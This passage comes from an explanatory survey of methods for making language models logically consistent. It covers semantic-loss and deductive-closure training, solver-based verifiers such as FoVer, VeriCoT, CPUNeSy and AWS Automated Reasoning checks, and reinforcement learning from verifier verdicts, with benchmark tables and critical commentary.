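| Ordinary fine-tuning on 75% of all facts | 97 | 98 |
| Semantic loss on 75% of all facts | 95 | 98 |

Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Ordinary fine-tuning did so badly on the premises because about 90% of the facts are false, and the model learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. The semantic loss avoided this and beat repair. With 5% of all the facts, the semantic loss scored 81 for F1 and 92 for consistency, compared with 72 and 82 for ordinary fine-tuning. It had no advantage once ordinary fine-tuning could use 75% of the facts, including many of the conclusions. This suggests rules are most useful when few labelled facts are available.

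The trained model was also faster than ConCoRD, taking 2,405 seconds on the test instead of 3,669. Calanzone and colleagues suspect that the knowledge carried over to new animals and plants because they were similar to the ones in training, as cockerels are to albatrosses.

They then trained Llama 2 7B, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, with different rules. The next table gives some of the scores on BeliefBank. "Average" covers six measures of factuality and consistency, including some not shown. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

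| Model | Factuality | Implication | Negation | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27 | 45 | 34 | 41 | 52.3 |
| The same, reasoning step by step | 52 | 64 | 40 | 59 | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 47 | 69 | 13 | 55 | 44.9 |
| 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 21 | 42 | 10 | 35 | 116.9 |
| 7B, semantic loss for negation | 22 | 50 | 48 | 46 | 62.2 |
| 7B, semantic loss for implication | 98 | 98 | 1 | 66 | 67.2 |
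| 7B, semantic loss for both | 75 | 79 | 82 | 80 | 62.2 |

Training on both implications and negations gave the best average, ahead even of a model ten times as large. The model trained only on implications followed them almost perfectly, but it gave a statement and its negation the same answer about 99% of the time. A model that answers yes to everything would also satisfy every implication and fail every negation.

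A test on EntailmentBank, a collection of multi-step arguments, shows that this is a real danger. The model trained on implications scored 98% for consistency, however long the argument was. But every statement in the test is true, and when Calanzone and colleagues asked the model for "yes" or "no", it answered "yes" 2,557 times, never answered "no", and gave 78 invalid answers. A program that always printed "yes" would have scored 100%. The model trained on both kinds of rule scored about 68%. When it had to choose between "true" and "false", it rejected two thirds of the true statements, about the same share as before training.

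Scores also depended on the wording of the answer choices. The model trained on negation scored 92 for negation when the choices were "true" and "false", and 100 when they were "yes" and "no". It scored 1 or less with either "correct" and "incorrect" or "right" and "wrong". Training had used only two wordings. The model trained on both kinds of rule was steadier, scoring between 76 and 91.

Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on six categories, such as "dog" and "boat", and tested it on 432 narrower ones to see whether properties would carry over from a category to its members. Factuality rose from 21 to 72 and consistency on implications from 41 to 80. But consistency on reversed implications, such as "if it is not an animal, it is not a dog", fell from 84 to 59.

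Perplexity rose by 19% in the model trained on both kinds of rule, so Calanzone and colleagues are a little generous in concluding that their training does not harm fluency. Ordinary fine-tuning, however, more than doubled perplexity. They repeated the combined training on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and its average rose from 52 to 78. They report a perplexity of 78.22 both before and after, which is surprising because training changed the model's parameters.

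### Letting the model work out the consequences

The semantic loss needs someone to supply facts and rules. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, got the language model to supply them itself. The deductive closure of a set of statements is the set of everything that follows from them. Their method trains a model on a small part of it:

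1. The process starts with a seed statement, which can come from a trusted source or from the model.
2. The model writes other statements that the seed implies, and some that contradict it.
3. The model estimates the probability that each statement is true.
4. A program chooses the most probable set of true/false labels that is consistent. If it labels the seed true, it must label the implications true and the contradictions false.
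5. The model is then fine-tuned on the statements with the label "true". For fact-checking, it also learns to answer "false" to the rest.

Suppose the seed is "an albatross is a fish", and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. The model then writes an implication, "an albatross has gills", to which it gives a probability of 0.2, and a contradiction, "an albatross is a bird", to which it gives 0.95. If the program labels the seed true, it must label the implication true and the contradiction false, and this combination has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.006. If it labels the seed false, it can give the other statements their more likely labels, false for the implication and true for the contradiction, for a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.304. The second combination is about fifty times as probable, so the program rejects the seed, which the model on its own would have accepted.

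Akyürek and colleagues prove that a model can learn from text it wrote itself under two conditions, for a simplified version of the method that leaves out the consistency check. The first is that the model's seed answers are correct with probability at least p\*. The second is that seeing a correct answer to a related question multiplies the model's chance of answering the new question correctly by at least 1/p\*, on average. If 80% of the seeds are correct, for example, a correct seed has to raise a 40% chance of a correct answer to at least 50%. The correct seeds then help enough to make up for the incorrect ones. The proof doesn't show how often real models meet these conditions.

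Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B. One test was CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and other things. With no outside facts, training raised accuracy from 71.7% to 83.5%, compared with 77.5% when the consistency check was left out. Training on likely seeds alone gave 80.0%, and results varied by several points between runs, so it is less clear how much the implications and contradictions added.

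They also compared training with repair. The repair method generated implications and contradictions for each test claim and chose a consistent labelling, without training the model, and scored 77.7%. Training on text of this kind scored up to 85.5%, but in this case the model had seen the test claims, without their labels, during training.

Akyürek and colleagues tested consistency more directly using 250 pairs of similar claims, one labelled true and the other false, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". Before training, the model called both claims true in 34.4% of pairs. Training reduced this to 19.2%, but training on the seeds alone reduced it to 20.4%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the generated implications and contradictions.

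The method had a clearer advantage in teaching the model new facts. If a model learns that Rishi Sunak has replaced Boris Johnson as prime minister, it should also change its answer about who is married to the prime minister. Akyürek and colleagues taught Llama 2 ten new facts and asked questions that required combining them with other knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning got 0.7% right, and the best version of their method got 41.7%. With 1,000 new facts, the scores were 4.1% and 15.4%.

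These new facts were deliberately false, such as "country music originated in the United Kingdom", so that the model could not already know them. Akyürek and colleagues warn that someone could likewise use the method to make a model produce consistent misinformation.

Deductive closure training also helps with the "reversal curse", in which a model that learns "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". After ordinary fine-tuning on statements that named a celebrity's parent, the model could name the child of a given parent only 2.2% of the time. Deductive closure training raised this to 48.3%, but accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. When the training statements matched people with descriptions, accuracy on the reversed questions stayed below 16%.

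No formal tool checks whether the generated statements follow from the seed. The same model writes them, and in some versions it also checks them a second time, which raised accuracy on CREAK only from 83.5% to 83.7%. The program in step 4 can enforce only the relations that the model identifies. If the model wrongly identifies "can fly" as following from "is a bird", the program may reject one of two true statements, "a penguin is a bird" or "a penguin cannot fly".

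### Rules that are easy to satisfy by chance

A model could satisfy many of these rules by guessing. A model that answered by tossing coins would obey the daffodil rule 75% of the time, because three of the four combinations of answers are allowed. The 64% in the worked example is therefore worse than chance.

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* by counting a model as consistent on an example only if it gives the rule a higher probability than coin-tossing would. They tested models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families with up to 14 billion parameters. These were base models, which have not had the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

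Richardson and colleagues looked at how the models would complete a sentence, instead of asking them for "true" or "false". The probabilities need adjusting, because many words could acceptably come next and each may have a low probability. One small model gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055 after "A computer is not an". Adjusting for the number of plausible alternatives raised this to 0.58, compared with 0.001 after "A computer is an".

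No model beat chance on more than 23.1% of the negation examples. On simple implications, the larger models often did worse than the smaller ones. The smallest Gemma model beat chance on 79.7% of examples and the largest on 45.2%. The larger models tended to give a specific statement, such as "a golden retriever is a dog", a higher probability than a broader one that follows from it, such as "a golden retriever is a mammal". Richardson and colleagues caution that this does not mean larger models are worse at reasoning overall. It may partly reflect how people write, since they would usually call a golden retriever a dog rather than a mammal.

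Their analysis also suggests a limit to what a model can learn from simple rules. The gradient of the semantic loss contains the factor 1/P, where P is the probability that the model obeys the rule. For a model that does at least as well as chance on an implication, P is at least 0.75, so this factor is at most 1.33. Ordinary training on a sentence of n words is like training on a rule that all n predictions must be right. Coin-tossing would satisfy that rule with probability only 1/2ⁿ, so the factor can be far larger.

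Richardson and colleagues conclude that replacing ordinary training with weaker logical rules may not give a model a stronger signal to learn from. They think rules may be more useful for identifying which examples a model should learn from, but they have not yet trained models to test this.

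## How can a verifier check a model's statements as they are written?

Training can't guarantee that a model's next answer will obey the rules. A verifier that runs alongside the model can test each answer before anyone relies on it, but something must first translate that answer into logic.

### One claim, from text to verdict

Suppose a company's handbook says that full-time staff with 12 months' service may take leave. The records show that Ana is full-time and has 8 months' service. Her manager asks a chatbot about her, and it replies, "Ana works full-time, so she may take leave." A typical system would check this in six steps:

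1. A language model splits the reply into separate claims. The one that matters here is "Ana may take leave".
2. A language model translates the rule, the facts and the claim into formulas. They have to share a vocabulary. If the rule said "MayTakeLeave" and the claim said "EntitledToLeave", the solver would treat these as unrelated properties.
3. Some systems ask the model for background premises that the text leaves out, such as that "12 months' service" means at least 12 months.
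4. A solver tests the premises for consistency, then tests the claim and its negation against them.
5. The system returns "entailed", "contradicted" or "neither".
6. If the claim isn't entailed, the system sends the verdict and the relevant formulas back to the model, which revises its reply.

The translation might look like this:

- Rule: ∀x ((FullTime(x) ∧ Months(x) ≥ 12) → MayTakeLeave(x))
- Fact: FullTime(ana)
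- Fact: Months(ana) = 8
- Claim: MayTakeLeave(ana)

The verdict is "neither" because the solver finds no contradiction with the claim or with its negation. The rule covers people with at least 12 months' service and doesn't settle whether anyone else qualifies, so Ana might qualify for leave in some other way.

But the handbook probably means that *only* these staff may take leave. To express this, the translator has to replace "if" (→) with "if and only if" (↔). Ana's leave would then require at least 12 months' service, and she has 8, so the verdict becomes "contradicted". The solver can also return the conflicting formulas, known as an unsatisfiable core. Here the core is the rule, the fact about her service and the claim. It doesn't include her full-time status, so the model can use it to identify her length of service as the problem. If the model changes its reply to "Ana may not take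 leave", the premises entail the new claim.

The solver made no mistake in either case. The verdict depended on one arrow, and the translator chose it.

The background premises can also change the verdict. Under the "if" reading, a model could add the premise "full-time staff with 6 months' service may take leave" to support its reply. Nothing in the handbook contradicts this premise, and adding it would change the verdict to "entailed". A system that lets a model add premises therefore needs to check where they came from.

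### Translating the whole problem

Two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, used a language model to translate an entire problem into logic and a solver to do the reasoning. They were designed to answer questions, not to check text a model had already written.

A solver can't run a formula with a syntax error. *FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) reports that LINC reduced this problem by taking a majority vote over several attempts, and that Logic-LM fell back on the model's own step-by-step reasoning. Pei and colleagues re-ran Logic-LM with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and counted every translation that failed to run as a wrong answer. One test was ProofWriter, a collection of small invented rulebases with questions whose answers are true, false or unknown. Only 50.5% of the translations ran, and 73.3% of those gave the right answer. The overall score was therefore 37.0%, compared with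 43.5% when GPT-4o reasoned in text.

The result was similar on FOLIO, a set of more natural problems written by people. Logic-LM was right on 82.9% of the problems it could run but only 62.1% overall, while reasoning in text scored 72.4%. The solver may have helped when it got a usable translation, but the problems that ran could also have been easier. Some of the failures on ProofWriter happened because GPT-4o kept writing negations, which the older logic program Logic-LM used for that test did not directly support.

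Both systems did even worse on contracts. In *CPUNeSy*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested them on ContractNLI, where the task is to decide whether a contract supports a given statement. Logic-LM scored 0% with each of two language models, and LINC scored 16.0% with one and 0.2% with the other. The same models scored about 80% when they reasoned in text. Li and colleagues were comparing Logic-LM and LINC with their own system, on a task neither was designed for, so the results are better evidence that translating whole problems into logic is brittle than that it could never work on contracts.

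### Allowing only steps that follow

The logic engine can also limit what the model can write. In LogicGuide, which Poesia and colleagues published in 2024, the model first formalizes its assumptions. Before the model states a conclusion, the engine works out which statements follow from those assumptions, and the model has to choose one. If the model had translated Ana's handbook correctly, under either reading of the rule, it could not have chosen "Ana may take leave".

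Poesia and colleagues reported accuracy gains of up to 35% with GPT-3-generation models. This method prevents invalid steps instead of finding them afterwards, but the assumptions still come from the model. If the model wrongly wrote that Ana had 18 months' service, the engine would offer the wrong conclusion as a valid step.

### Checking reasoning written in ordinary English

Pei and colleagues built FoVer to check the kind of reasoning that chatbots normally write. It uses a language model to translate the reasoning into a short Python program for the solver Z3. The program lists the text's claims, definitions of its terms, any common knowledge the argument needs, and the conclusion.

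FoVer then adds these premises in stages. If the claims contradict each other, it reports a paradox. If a definition causes a contradiction, it removes that definition. If the common knowledge causes one, it reports an error. It also rejects any program that lists the conclusion as a definition or as common knowledge, since that would make the proof trivial. After these checks, it tests the conclusion and its negation.

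Pei and colleagues compared FoVer's verdicts with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 Anthropic model), which worked without a solver. Each test used 120 to 203 examples. The StrategyQA and MuSiQue examples are real step-by-step answers by language models, which people had labelled as logically correct or not. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, with common knowledge switched on.

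| Test | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with FoVer | Claude alone | Claude with FoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 43.5 | 89.5 | 54.5 | 91.0 |
| FOLIO | 72.4 | 70.9 | 75.4 | 75.9 |
| MuSiQue | 55.0 | 74.2 | 64.2 | 78.3 |
| StrategyQA | 79.2 | 59.2 | 75.8 | 68.3 |

FoVer did best where the language was plain, as in MuSiQue, which mostly asks about specific people, places and other facts. StrategyQA contains ambiguous phrases such as "longer than every number discovered in Pi". With GPT-4o, 28% of the StrategyQA programs failed to run. Many of FoVer's errors on the real answers came from giving a function the wrong type of object, for example by asking for the birth year of a city.

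When FoVer improved on the models' own judgement, it did so by accepting more of the valid arguments. The models often rejected these, sometimes because they confused whether an argument was valid with whether its statements were true.

Adding common knowledge raised Claude's score on StrategyQA from 53.3% to 68.3%. But it lowered GPT-4o's score on ProofWriter from 95.5% to 89.5%, because ProofWriter's invented rules often contradict real-world facts. If a rulebase includes "albatrosses are fish", a model that adds "albatrosses are not fish" creates a contradiction.

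FoVer also found mistakes in the tests. Some ProofWriter questions were labeled "unknown", but FoVer derived answers that Pei and colleagues confirmed by hand. So when a solver disagrees with an answer key, the translation isn't always wrong.

### Checking one step at a time

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks each step of a model's reasoning as a separate claim. The system translates the step into a formula, reusing its existing vocabulary where it can, and Z3 tests the formula against everything established so far. If the step is neither entailed nor contradicted, a language model looks for supporting premises in the question, a source document or common sense. A step fails if it contradicts earlier statements, if it lacks enough support, or if the system cannot translate it.

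In the paper's main example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The first step in the reasoning is that he is at most 18. Nothing so far entails this, so the system adds a commonsense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. The next step is that children of 18 or younger who live with a parent qualify. The source document has a broader rule, for children under 21, which entails this one. Together these steps establish that Charlie qualifies.

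The premise "at most 18" doesn't contradict the statement that Charlie is "at most 15", because a ten-year-old satisfies both. Feng and colleagues say the system would have found a contradiction if the reasoning had instead included that statement, but it would also need a premise that sets a lower limit on his age. Ana's rule has the same kind of gap, which people readily fill in but a solver doesn't.

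Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Besides ProofWriter, they used BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions about research abstracts, and SARA, a set of questions about tax law. All figures in the table are percentages, and those for reasoning that failed are calculated from the others.

| Test | Reasoning that passed | Correct answers overall | Correct when reasoning passed | Correct when reasoning failed |
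|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 75.8 | 94.1 | 61 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 | 81.4 | 84.3 | 80 |
| SARA | 15.2 | 80.0 | 87.0 | 79 |

A pass is good evidence that the answer is right on ProofWriter, but very weak evidence on BioASQ, where answers whose reasoning failed were correct almost as often. On each of the three tests, most of the reasoning failed, usually for lack of support. Accepting only verified answers would have meant rejecting about 44% of the correct ones on ProofWriter, 74% on BioASQ and 83% on SARA.

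Far less would have passed without the added premises: 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. VeriCoT therefore depends heavily on premises from a language model. Feng and colleagues had another language model judge these premises, and it accepted 84% of the commonsense ones for the tax questions. The premises are written in English, so a person can at least inspect them.

When reasoning failed, the system showed Claude what had gone wrong and asked it to try again. Pass rates rose to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA. But the share of correct answers barely changed, falling from 75.8% to 74.1% on ProofWriter and rising by less than two points on the other tests. Revision mostly made the reasoning easier to verify rather than improving the answers. Feng and colleagues also used the verdicts to train a smaller model.

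*Prove What You Can* (2026) combines step-by-step checking with a plan for the whole argument. The model first writes a compact proof tree in English, showing which claims support which others. The system then translates one inference at a time into formal logic, using only the statements that directly support it. This should keep each translation short, and a failed check shows which inference to repair.

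### Controlling what enters the formal record

Li and colleagues designed CPUNeSy to prevent a model from putting a false premise, or even its preferred answer, into the solver's input. The model can propose facts and simple if-then rules, but each must pass a gate to be admitted. In Ana's case, the model could propose that she is full-time or has 8 months' service, but not that she may take leave, because that conclusion must come from a rule.

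Even with this restriction, the model can misread the records. For natural-language tasks, CPUNeSy therefore has the model extract the facts twice and checks that both attempts lead to the same result. On contracts, a language model also checks the facts against the source. If any check fails, the system gives no answer.

One test contained 240 legal questions that take two to four steps of reasoning. Some questions leave out a step, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The best result without a solver was 87.9%. A solver with no gate scored 98.8%, and the full system scored 97.1%, so the solver accounted for essentially all of the accuracy gain. In these runs, the prompt specified which facts the model could propose. Li and colleagues later tested the gate itself by inserting forbidden conclusions into the recorded proposals.

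The full system answered 233 questions, all correctly, and declined the other seven. Compared with the solver alone, it gave two fewer wrong answers but declined six more questions and used about 145,000 more tokens. Ignoring the extra computation, this is worthwhile if a wrong answer is more than three times as bad as no answer.

On the contract questions, the extra check against the source withheld 63 of the 252 wrong answers that the model DeepSeek gave in both attempts, along with 51 correct ones. With another model, Seed, it withheld more correct answers (14) than wrong ones (8 of 128).

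Asking a model twice helps only if it makes different mistakes each time. Li and colleagues express this with a bound on the error rate. Suppose that for a share β of questions, the model tends to repeat the same misreading, and escapes it on any attempt with probability at most σ, which is less than ½. On the other questions, each attempt is right with probability at least ½ + δ. If the attempts are otherwise independent and the system gives an answer only when a majority of k attempts agree, then

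β(1 − e^(−2k(½ − σ)²)) ≤ error rate ≤ β + e^(−2kδ²)

As k grows, both exponential terms approach zero and the error rate approaches β. For example, if β is 5%, σ is 0.1 and δ is 0.4, twenty attempts give an error rate between 4.99% and 5.17%, and further attempts can't lower it much below 5%.

This may explain why the system didn't help every model. On the legal questions, it lowered accuracy by 7.9 points for both DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-72B, compared with the better of two methods without a solver. These models' two attempts often contained the same error.

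On a test of medical calculations, CPUNeSy with DeepSeek declined to answer a third of the questions and was right on 95.2% of the others. When Li and colleagues passed the declined questions to DeepSeek without verification, 90.4% of all the answers were right, compared with 85.5% for DeepSeek working from the reference material alone. A system like this would need to tell users which answers it had verified.

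### When a solver makes the answers worse

*Proof of Thought* (Ganguly, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the clearest failures. Its system translates a question and relevant facts from the model's own knowledge into a program for Z3. In a test on 1,000 yes/no questions from StrategyQA, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", 17.6% of the programs did not run, even with two chances to repair errors. The system answered "yes" in 91.4% of the cases where that was correct, but also in 54% of the cases where the right answer was "no".

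This is probably partly because the system answers "yes" if the formulas are satisfiable, which means only that the claim is consistent with the premises. One question is whether the high jumper Javier Sotomayor could jump over an average giraffe. The model supplied his best jump, 2.45 metres, and a giraffe's height, 5.5 metres, so the solver ruled it out. If the model had left out the giraffe's height, the formulas would have been satisfiable with a giraffe two metres tall, and the system would have answered "yes". On the "if" reading of the handbook, the system would also answer that Ana may take leave.

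The system also did worse than ordinary reasoning on 103 photographs of dangerous workplaces, recognising 81.6% of the hazards, while GPT-4 recognised 99.0% by reasoning in text. This is a weak test because all the photographs came from a collection of extremely hazardous situations, so a program that always answered "hazard" would have scored 100%.

*Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, testing five models on the same problems both when they answered in text and when they wrote a program for Z3. ProntoQA, like ProofWriter, contains artificial logic problems. Each table cell gives the percentage of correct answers in text, then with the solver.

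| Model | StrategyQA | ProntoQA | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 78.3 / 79.8 | 100 / 99.8 | 88.9 / 94.2 | 94.5 / 50.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 82.9 / 67.2 | 100 / 45.0 | 80.6 / 58.0 | 93.3 / 59.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 85.8 / 77.6 | 99.4 / 74.4 | 94.2 / 49.4 | 92.5 / 52.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.9 / 53.6 | 98.2 / 90.0 | 49.0 / 66.6 | 90.1 / 56.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 67.6 / 45.0 | 99.8 / 99.8 | 40.6 / 75.4 | 90.2 / 73.2 |

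Reasoning in text scored higher in fifteen of the twenty comparisons, the solver scored higher in four, and one was a tie. The solver's biggest gains were on ProofWriter, for the two models that were weakest at reasoning in text. DeepSeek R1 solved 94% of those problems by itself, and translation cut its score almost in half.

On FOLIO, Flash Lite's 90.2% in text is far above the 72.4% that Pei and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, so the two papers may have selected or scored the problems differently. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may translate more reliably. CPUNeSy's 2026 results suggest that a solver can still help a great deal when an answer depends on a chain of explicit rules, but its contract results show that reading the source correctly remains difficult.

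A system could avoid some of this damage by detecting doubtful translations. Ganguly and colleagues sampled several programs for each problem and measured how much their grammatical structure varied. On ProofWriter, one such measure scored 0.93 at distinguishing o3-mini's correct results from its wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.54 for Flash Lite. Combining several measures and declining the most doubtful cases cut errors by between 14% and 100%, depending on the model and the test.

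### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a verifier of this kind through Bedrock, its platform for building applications with language models. A customer starts with a written policy, such as a leave handbook. In the product, a policy is a set of formal rules and a list of the variables they use, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*.

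*VERAFI* (2025), a paper about verifying financial answers, summarises the translation method that Bayless and colleagues described in a 2025 paper. A language model turns the policy into rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers such as Z3, and keeps an English version beside each formula. The customer can read the English to check the rules before they go into use. A company that meant "only staff with 12 months' service" could then notice that the formula is less restrictive.

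When a chatbot answers a question, the product translates the question and answer and compares them with the policy. It can return one of the findings listed in AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding*. A reply that Ana may take leave would be "invalid" under the "if and only if" rule. Under the "if" rule it would be "satisfiable", meaning it could be true or false depending on further assumptions. If the policy contradicts itself, the finding is "impossible", so the product doesn't treat a reply as proven merely because inconsistent premises entail every statement.

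The product does not always return a verdict on whether an answer is valid. According to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, the customer sets a confidence threshold for the translation, and if the system's confidence falls below it, the product returns the finding "translation ambiguous" instead.

AWS advertises a verification accuracy of up to 99% for the checks, and its *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the customer's rules. The guarantee can apply only to the formulas, since a language model still has to translate the customer's policy and the chatbot's answers into them. The threshold exists because that translation is sometimes uncertain.

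The 99% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the system declines to judge, and there seems to be no public figure for this. Suppose it examined 1,000 answers, declined to judge 800 and judged 198 of the remaining 200 correctly. Its accuracy on the answers it judged would be 99%, but four fifths of the answers would have gone unchecked. VeriCoT, a research system most of whose authors work at AWS, passed only 15% to 45% of the reasoning it examined, but it has a different task, so we can't infer from its rates how often the product declines. Customers can measure how often it declines on their own questions. If they set a higher threshold, they should expect fewer wrong verdicts but more answers without a verdict.

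## Can a verifier's verdicts train the model?

A verifier that runs alongside a chatbot can catch an error, but this doesn't make the chatbot less likely to repeat it. Developers can also use the verdicts as training data. The semantic loss provides a gradient for training, but a solver or proof checker returns only a pass or a fail, so training on its verdicts has to compare outputs that passed with outputs that failed.

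### From a verdict to a training signal

Suppose a model answers the question about Ana's leave eight times, and a verifier passes two of the answers. The simplest approach is to discard the six failures and fine-tune the model on the other two. *Preference optimization* uses the failures too. It pairs a passing answer with a failing one and trains the model to make the first more likely relative to the second.

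*Euclean* (2026) tried both methods on an 8-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean. After this training, the model proved 15.1% of a set of geometry problems, up from 13.6%. The paper attributes the small gain to a shortage of geometry problems in existing collections of formal proofs.

If a verifier can judge individual reasoning steps, its verdicts can be labels for training a *process reward model*, which learns to judge each step. Once trained, this model can score reasoning in ordinary English, which a solver cannot process.

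In reinforcement learning, the verdicts serve as rewards, and the model keeps producing new answers as it learns. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. If answer i earns the reward rᵢ, its *advantage* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, Ana's eight answers have a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each pass then has an advantage of 1.73 and each fail −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the question provides no signal. This method can therefore make the model better at a problem only if the model already solves it occasionally.

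More detailed verdicts can help with training. A Lean proof is a sequence of tactics, and when a proof fails, Lean reports where the errors are. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) scored tactics before the first error differently from those at or after it. With 64 attempts per problem, this training raised one model's score from 56.7% to 59.2% on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, but left it at about 19% on the harder ProofNet. A second model gained less than a percentage point on each.

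### Scoring each step of an argument

Lean problems are already in a formal language. Xu, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LogicReward*, wanted to reward valid reasoning in English. They took about 6,000 questions from eight collections of logic and language problems, including ProofWriter and FOLIO, and generated eight answers to each, five with Qwen3-8B and three with GPT-4o. Each step of an answer states the premises it uses and the inference it draws. The system scores it like this:

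1. A program compares each premise in the step with the premises in the question, and scores how similar it is to the closest one. This should catch invented premises.
2. A language model adds assumptions that the step leaves unstated, such as that "Dad" and "father" mean the same.
3. A language model translates the step for the proof assistant Isabelle. The step scores 1 if Isabelle can prove it, and 0 if the translation is grammatical but the proof fails. If the translation is ungrammatical, the score is the average probability that a language model gave to the words of the inference.
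4. The system averages the two scores for each step, and then averages over all the steps. This counts for half the total, and a correct final answer counts for the other half.

The best answer to each question became an example for fine-tuning. The best and worst together became a pair for preference optimization.

Under the third rule, if the average word probability is 0.9, a step with a garbled translation gets a logic score of 0.9, while a step with a readable translation that Isabelle can't prove gets 0. Isabelle could read only 13.5% of the translations without the added assumptions and 39.5% with them, so most steps' scores initially came from a language model's confidence.

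Xu and colleagues therefore revised two of the eight answers to each question. A language model used Isabelle's error messages to rewrite the added assumptions until the proof succeeded or the model ran out of attempts. This raised the share of answers that Isabelle could read to 72.6%, and the share that it verified as valid from 27.3% to 50.8%.

To compare rewards, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with the same questions and settings, changing only how they scored the answers. They tested it on unseen questions from the same eight collections. The averages in the paper don't match its individual scores, so the table gives both the printed average and the simple mean of the eight scores.

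| Reward | Printed average | Mean of the eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.4 | 61.1 |
| Word probabilities | 64.3 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 60.2 | 62.4 |
| Process reward model | 66.0 | 67.3 |
| LogicReward | 71.4 | 68.9 |

LogicReward ranks first either way, but its lead over the process reward model shrinks from 5.4 points to about 1.5. It scores higher on five of the eight tests but almost 11 points lower on ProofWriter.

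Qwen3-8B's mean score rose from 81.2 to 86.9, above OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 83.5. More than half of that gain came from FOLIO, where the score rose from 62.8 to 89.0. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons with other companies' models aren't entirely fair, because the training data may differ.

The LogicReward paper also reports results for the Llama version with parts of the method removed. By the printed averages, removing Isabelle's score cut accuracy from 71.4% to 62.5%, and removing the premise score cut it to 66.7%. Choosing training examples only by whether the final answer was correct gave 59.6%, slightly below the untrained model. When no reward could use the correct answers, LogicReward scored 64.3%, one percentage point more than a reward based on word probabilities.

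Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the reasoning improved, so Xu and colleagues read 100 correct answers from each of three models and looked for invalid steps, missing steps and unsupported assumptions. They judged the reasoning sound in 68% of the answers from the LogicReward model, compared with 57% for Qwen3-8B and 43% for a DeepSeek model of the same size.

### Training a model to judge steps

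Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, avoided translating English by using problems that are formal from the start. A language model solves each problem step by step in formal notation, and a solver or proof assistant is used to label each step. Their method is also called FoVer, but it is unrelated to Pei and colleagues' FoVer.

Take the premises "if Percy is an albatross, he is a bird", "if Percy is a bird, he is an animal" and "Percy is an albatross". A model might reason as follows:

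- Step 1: Percy is an albatross, and if he is an albatross he is a bird, so he is a bird.
- Step 2: Percy is a bird, and if he is an albatross he is a bird, so he is an animal.

Z3 tests each step against only the statements that step cites. The first step is correct. The second is incorrect because it cites the wrong rule, even though its conclusion follows from the full set of premises.

The usual automatic method could easily miss this error. It has a language model continue the solution several times from a step, and rates the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. A model that continued from step 2 would probably still conclude that Percy is an animal. This method also takes a lot of computation, since three of the five models that Kamoi and colleagues compared with theirs needed eight continuations for every step. People can label steps instead, but they often disagree.

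Kamoi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to label a step "correct" or "incorrect". The training set has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. Z3 checked the 20,000 steps that come from logic problems, and Isabelle checked the 20,000 that come from proofs about school-level word problems. They then tested the models on ordinary English reasoning.

The first row of the table shows how well the models separated right steps from wrong ones in mathematics, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The other rows show the percentage of problems for which the process reward model chose a solution with the right answer. A language model wrote seven solutions to each problem, and the process reward model chose the one whose weakest step scored highest. "Before" means the same model judged the steps without the extra training.

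| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding wrong steps | 67.4 | 77.3 | 75.9 | 85.8 |
| Logic | 48.9 | 50.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Mathematics | 53.0 | 54.7 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Natural language inference | 47.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Knowledge questions without mathematics | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.4 |
| Schedules, moving objects and word sorting | 74.0 | 80.0 | 69.7 | 70.7 |

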